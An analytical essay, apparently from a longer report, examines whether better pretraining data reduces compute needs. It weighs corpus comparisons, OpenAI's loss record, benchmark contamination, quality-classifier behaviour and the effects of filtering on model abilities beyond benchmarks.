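DatologyAI's figures come from a cleaner design. Its *Technical Deep-Dive* compared 2.7-billion-parameter models trained on 180 billion tokens each, with identical settings except for the corpus. The company's first curated corpus, a predecessor of BeyondWeb, had a multiplier of 7.7 over RedPajama and 3.4 over DCLM's corpus. Training on it gave an average score of 60.5% over 15 tests, compared with 52.0% for RedPajama and 56.1% for DCLM's corpus.

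DatologyAI discloses the kinds of methods it used: deduplication, filters, clustering, rephrasing, changes to the data mixture and extra weight for text that resembles chosen targets. It trained its filters on good examples from the same fields as its tests. It limited the extra weight and checked for leaked test questions, but the multipliers are probably larger on these tests than on unrelated ones.

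These multipliers isolate the effect of data because only the corpus differs. But they come from test runs of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and DatologyAI's customers may start with better text than RedPajama. Isolating the effect for a released model would require training it again on an older corpus at full cost, which developers have little reason to do.

### OpenAI's loss record

The loss series that Pachocki published shows that progress in pre-training sped up, but it doesn't show why. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the series, in which loss on OpenAI's code sample fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about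 0.76, began to produce major results in mathematics.

Converting the fall in loss over time into a reduction in compute requires knowing the compute used for each model, because the fall combines the effects of larger runs, better networks and better text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against training FLOPs instead of dates.

Even the combined gain is hard to express as compute, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the problems with using loss as a limit, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Suppose that loss above the floor falls with compute as quickly as in the Chinchilla law. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then be equivalent to:

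- about 6 times the compute if the floor is 0.3
- about 19 times if the floor is 0.5
- about 270 times if the floor is 0.65

The test consists entirely of code, so the loss also depends on how much code is in the training mixture. Raschka mentions the share of code among the unglamorous choices that may bring future gains. The chart doesn't show the training mixtures, so a change in the share of code would look the same as general progress.

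A tokenizer change may also have distorted the earlier part of the record. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would have a 5% higher loss per token, or 0.955 instead of 0.91. The total decline on METR's first line is about 0.07, so an uncorrected change of that size could hide most of the progress from 2023 to 2025. The article also reports that OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, though the article's author doubts this.

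If the acceleration is real, it could have a cause other than better data. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes it to a backlog of research at OpenAI. On this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for two years and solved the problem in early 2026. It could then apply two years of research at once and use chips it already had for much larger runs. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. The backlog could include improvements to the corpus, but the loss record can't show how large a part of it they were.

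Anthropic has now also published a record of its pre-training loss, which falls over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The two companies' curves are useful for judging whether progress is speeding up across the industry. To work out data's share of that progress, outsiders would need one of the companies to publish results from training runs that differed only in their corpus. Both presumably have many such results, since developers need them to choose their training text.

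### Rules with a fixed compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. If better data reduced compute needs by a factor of 1.5 each year, a level of ability that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would take under 10²⁵ two years later, and a new model with that ability would fall below the threshold. A limit based on loss, which Pachocki proposes, would still apply to a model that reached the same loss with less compute. But the rate of 1.5 comes from runs a million times smaller than the threshold, and the saving from data may be different near the threshold. In Apple's experiments, the multiplier of DCLM's classifier roughly halved when training became ten times longer. Improvements to the network may instead save more as training grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*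 (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that reduces compute needs by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 at 10²⁵. A large saving over a 2019 corpus also doesn't mean that this year's text is much better than last year's. To decide how quickly to lower the threshold, a regulator would need comparisons of recent corpora in runs near 10²⁵ FLOPs, which only the largest developers can afford.

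## Whether the savings extend beyond the benchmarks used to choose the data

Developers choose filters, mixtures and rephrasing prompts by training small models and keeping whatever raises their benchmark scores. They usually measure the compute saving on the same or similar benchmarks. A multiplier of 3 could therefore mean that a model needs a third as much compute to learn everything, or just to do well on those benchmarks.

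A new corpus can raise a score in three ways:

- It may contain the test's own questions and answers, for example on a page of exam solutions that somebody posted online.
- It may contain text that resembles the test in form or subject. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) shows the page that one of its quality classifiers scored highest in a sample of 10,000. It is a forum post by a student who is stuck on a logic exercise about contrapositives.
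- It may make the model better at understanding text in general, which would help with novels and contracts as much as with exams.

Practice with exam-style text is worth something if users ask exam-style questions. It just doesn't reduce the compute needed for anything else.

### Leaked and reworded questions

To find leaked questions, developers usually search the corpus for sequences of words that also appear in the test. Marin's pipeline looks for 13 words in a row. The invented question "Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar during photosynthesis?" has 14 words and therefore two 13-word sequences, and changing any word except the first or last breaks both. The search would miss a web page that says, "During photosynthesis, plants make sugar from a gas they absorb from the air. Which gas is it?" The longest sequence that page shares with the test question is "from the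 air", and a search for sequences that short would flag many pages that don't contain the question.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take forbidden shortcuts, cites two earlier results on test questions leaking into training data. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that searches for matching text miss paraphrased questions, and Matton and colleagues described in 2024 how test material can enter through datasets derived from a benchmark. A model used to rephrase training data could add to the problem if it has memorized test questions and writes them out in new words.

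Comparing meanings instead of words finds more of the overlap between training data and test questions, but it takes a lot of compute. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, which makes about 5 million pairs. Comparing the nearly 3 billion documents in DCLM-Baseline with the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU would involve about 40 trillion pairs, so for a whole corpus developers have to use searches that need less compute.

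When Li and colleagues removed passages matching MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline, their model's MMLU score rose slightly, but their search would have missed reworded questions. The BETR result in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* is better evidence against leakage. BETR ranks pages by similarity in meaning, so using the actual test questions as its target should have selected any reworded copies, yet scores hardly changed.

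### Practice at the test task

Resemblance between the training data and the tests is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the savings. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the tests during training, including adding instructions with answers to the corpus and choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores. They don't regard this as cheating, but argue it makes comparisons between models misleading.

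They collected 56 base models (models without later training as assistants) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here A is accuracy, C is training compute, r is the score from guessing, and c_e is the log compute at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

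The researchers then trained every model on the same set of examples for each benchmark and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

Memorized answers can't easily explain this pattern, because the newer models' lead depended on how the researchers asked the questions. The usual method for ARC and HellaSwag compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead with this method. A lead appeared when the researchers listed all the options in the prompt, as MMLU does. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when they scored each answer as a continuation instead. Newer models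 seem to have been better at handling multiple-choice questions, but they didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

A small amount of training on practice questions can raise a benchmark score as much as a large increase in compute. The older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 10²² FLOPs, but after training on 64,000 practice questions, or roughly 20 million tokens, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰. By the usual definition, that is a compute multiplier of 17. A filter that happens to keep more quiz pages could produce a large multiplier in the same way, at least when scores are near chance.

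Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that "higher quality" corpora may owe much of their advantage to containing more test-like text. Their example is DCLM-Baseline, which was filtered by a classifier trained on a popular set of instructions with answers. They didn't test this suggestion, and their 56 models differ in much more than their corpora. A direct test would train the same architecture on a baseline and a curated corpus at several compute budgets, train every resulting model on the same test-like examples, and then recalculate the compute multiplier. If the multiplier fell from 2.6 to 1.2, most of the original saving would have come from test-like text in the curated corpus. Nobody appears to have published this test for filtered and unfiltered web text.

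There is an indirect clue in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. It gives MMLU scores for 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens of each corpus, and for a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, that could look up ten passages from the corpus before answering:

| Corpus | MMLU after training on it | MMLU when looking up passages in it |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 53.4 | 74.5 |
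| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 75.2 |

FineWeb-Edu is as useful as DCLM when a model looks things up in it, so the 10.5-point lead from training on DCLM probably doesn't come from facts that FineWeb-Edu lacks. DCLM could give the model more practice in answering questions, or it could repeat facts more often. Repetition would help in training because a model has to see a fact many times to store it, though it can look up a fact that appears only once.

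Equal practice might also erase real differences between models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, provide some reassurance. They prepared each model for a test with reinforcement learning, first using a single solved example and then rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. On math tests, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning started an average of 27 points ahead of the base model, but this lead almost vanished after the preparation. Models trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, however, kept a consistent lead. Gains from learning from a stronger model can evidently remain after equal practice, which is mildly encouraging for rephrased text.

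Wang and Heckel also found that when they used ordinary fine-tuning instead, accuracy on one math test varied by over 16% depending on the practice dataset. A study of corpora would therefore need to try several practice datasets.

### What a quality classifier selects

Even the developers of a filter may be wrong about what it does. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (earlier titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested and rejected the common explanation that a classifier trained on good examples finds more text like them.

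They took web text from the 32-trillion-token corpus RedPajama-V2 and trained classifiers on different sets of good examples, such as OpenOrca (3 million instructions with answers) and KnowledgePile (1 million documents). For each set, they kept different shares of the web text, always enough to avoid repeating any in training, and trained models with 350 million parameters on what they kept. They measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy and their loss on the good examples.

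Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy, but loss on the good examples fell at first and then rose. It should have kept falling if the filtered text had resembled those examples more and more. With the strictest filters, models trained on text chosen to resemble OpenOrca or KnowledgePile predicted those collections worse than models trained on unfiltered text did. The one exception was a classifier that used ARC-Easy's own questions as its good examples.

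The explanation lies in what the classifier calculates. An ideal classifier gives a document x the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_H(x)}{p_H(x) + p_W(x)}$$

where p_H is how common such a document is among the good examples and p_W is how common it is on the web. Only the ratio of the two affects the ranking. Suppose that encyclopedia articles make up 30% of the good examples and 10% of the web text, while short exam answers make up 5% and 0.1%. The ratios are 3 and 50, so a strict filter keeps the exam answers first, although articles are six times as common among the good examples. The filter prefers whatever is most unlike the ordinary web.

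Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring parts were also closest to ARC-Easy in content. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth improved its ARC-Easy score, but fine-tuning it on the same number of tokens from the whole collection didn't.

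They conclude that the classifier filters the good examples as well as the web, and that this is useful because good examples that resemble ordinary web pages are probably worse. But much of the evidence that these examples are worse is their distance from a benchmark. That distance is also consistent with the objection that the classifier simply moves the corpus towards exam questions.

A second experiment compared two corpora filtered from the same web text. The first was the top 20% according to an OpenOrca classifier. The second was the top 1% according to a new classifier, trained with the first corpus as its examples of good text. Accuracy was 50.1% with the first corpus and 53.8% with the second. The paper presents this result as showing that filtering beats unlimited high-quality data. But the "high-quality data" was loosely filtered web text, so the result may show little more than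 that a strict filter beats a loose one on this kind of test.

### Testing quality without a benchmark

The same paper proposes a definition of quality that doesn't depend on exams. Corpus A is better than corpus B if a model trained on A predicts held-out text from *B* better than a model trained on B does. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model trained on B would always predict B's text at least as well, but in a real run the model trained on A can do better if A is easier to learn from.

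To check that the definition makes sense, the researchers controlled quality directly by shuffling all the tokens in a chosen share of documents, then trained models on mixtures with different shares. In most cases, a model trained on a cleaner mixture predicted a dirtier mixture better than a model trained on that dirtier mixture. The exception was the model trained on no shuffled documents, presumably because it had never seen shuffled text. The pattern held fairly well from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, though longer training narrowed it.

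Corpora made with the OpenOrca classifier showed no such order. A stricter filter didn't make models better at predicting less filtered text.

This is a problem for the exchange rate, which assumes that a token of better text is worth q baseline tokens whatever the test text is. That assumption roughly holds for shuffling, as it did for the random tokens in Subramanyam and colleagues' experiments, but not for filtering with a quality classifier. For strictly filtered text, q was above 1 on ARC-Easy and below 1 on the collections that the filter was meant to imitate. However, the models were small, and most of the accuracy results come from one benchmark.

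Classifiers also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average grade from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and the averages from two Nemotron-CC classifiers rose slightly more. At the usual threshold of 3, between 5 and 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted. Rephrasing does improve training text, so the higher grades aren't necessarily wrong. But a page with nothing new to teach can evidently pass the filter if it is written in an encyclopedic style.

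### After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Hardly anyone uses a base model without further training, and if that training brings every model to the same level, a saving in pre-training is worth much less. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) followed the effect of pre-training data through all the later stages of training. At Nvidia, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline used only a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For the other models, 20% of the training tokens were questions with reasoned answers, mostly about mathematics, science and programming.

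After pre-training, the best of these models led the baseline by 11 points on average. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, one of them led by nearly 19. Akter and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows. But they used harder tests at the later stage, and the four tests they used at both stages give a more mixed result:

| Tests (average of two) | Stage | Baseline | With reasoning data | Lead |
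|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH-500 | After pre-training | 47.2 | 72.4 | 25.2 |
| GSM8K and MATH-500 | After all stages | 77.9 | 90.1 | 12.2 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | After pre-training | 47.1 | 54.5 | 7.4 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | After all stages | 38.9 | 64.9 | 26.0 |

The lead halved in mathematics but more than tripled on the two knowledge tests, partly because the baseline's score on those tests fell by 8 points. Some of that fall may be due to the researchers using different testing software at the two stages.

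Still, a lead of 12 points in mathematics is large, and more practice didn't remove it. Doubling the baseline's fine-tuning data raised its average from 26.6 to 34.0, below the 37.3 of the weakest model with reasoning data. This seems to contradict the result that equal practice closes the gap between old and new models, but the amounts of data are very different. A model can learn much more from some 200 billion tokens of reasoned answers than how to handle a multiple-choice question.

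How much of the advantage remains depends on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on a small set of long, careful solutions, the models with reasoning data averaged 45.0 and the baseline scored 29.9. The models with reasoning data averaged only 31.5 after fine-tuning on a larger and more varied set.

Aynetdinov and colleagues provide the closest evidence on filtering web pages, which none of the work above involved. Their German models gave more correct answers after instruction tuning if they had been pre-trained on filtered text.

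Base scores can also hide a benefit. Adding the careful solutions to the varied reasoning data made no difference after pre-training (both models averaged 64.1), but after identical fine-tuning the model that had seen them led by 4 points. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), base models' accuracy on common knowledge benchmarks correlated only weakly with their results on HealthBench, a medical test, after instruction tuning. *No Second Run* (2026) offers a way to measure what base scores miss. For most models, the score after N units of fine-tuning data rises roughly as

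$$s(N) = s(N_0) + k \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

where N₀ is the amount at the first measurement and k is the gain from ten times as much data. Two corpora could give equal base scores and different values of k. A multiplier calculated from base models would then be 1, although one corpus leads to a better finished model.

### What strict filters throw away

A benchmark average can rise while a model gets worse at something the benchmarks leave out. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports an early example from 2021, in which Gao found that aggressive filtering can lower the scores of GPT-like models on a wide range of tasks. According to Mohri and colleagues, Gao suspected that the cause was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people optimize for it.

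Quality filtering removes some kinds of text more than others. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that classifiers may remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language because it doesn't resemble their examples of good writing. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subjects and found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier strongly favors some subjects, such as science.

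A filter can also only select from the text available in a language. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), filtering improved Romanian models on translated versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. But the filtered corpus had much less text on science, mathematics and technology than its English counterpart, and more on business and food. A multiplier measured in English may not carry over to a language with so little of the text the filter selects for.

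Developers can repair a known gap, such as a lack of code, by adding another source. Rare knowledge is harder to replace because nobody has a list of what is missing. If a classifier keeps a tenth of all pages, regardless of whether they contain a particular fact, a fact that appears on 50 pages has a 0.5% chance of disappearing, while one that appears on five pages has a 59% chance. The chance is higher still if the five pages are of a kind the classifier tends to reject, such as old forum posts about repairing a particular tractor. Scores on tests like MMLU would hardly change, since most of the questions are about things that many pages explain.

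### Gains outside the target tests

Some of the saving extends to other tests. BETR still had a compute multiplier of about 3 on the ten core tests when it targeted 39 others, but targeting the core ten saved no compute on the 39 in one of the two data pools. It seems to matter a great deal that the targets are broad. However, the 39 are also benchmarks and share some conventions with the core ten.

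Measuring loss on ordinary documents avoids the question format. Liang's gains in bits per byte were on evaluation material, so they only partly answer the objection that the savings are confined to benchmarks. In the smallest runs by Mohri and colleagues, unfiltered text gave the highest loss, and the trends were the same on all three test collections. One of these is C4, which its developers cleaned with simple rules rather than by choosing text that resembled exams. At least part of the saving from filtering therefore applies to general English prose for a developer with little compute.

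The savings that extend beyond the benchmarks used to choose the data probably come mostly from the early, looser stages of filtering. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, moderate filtering lowered the loss on most sets of good examples, while stricter filtering raised it again even as ARC-Easy scores kept climbing. Removing spam and broken pages helps a model predict almost any clean text. Going from the top 20% of pages to the top 1% may still reduce the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but the developer should check how it affects the model's performance on other text and tasks.
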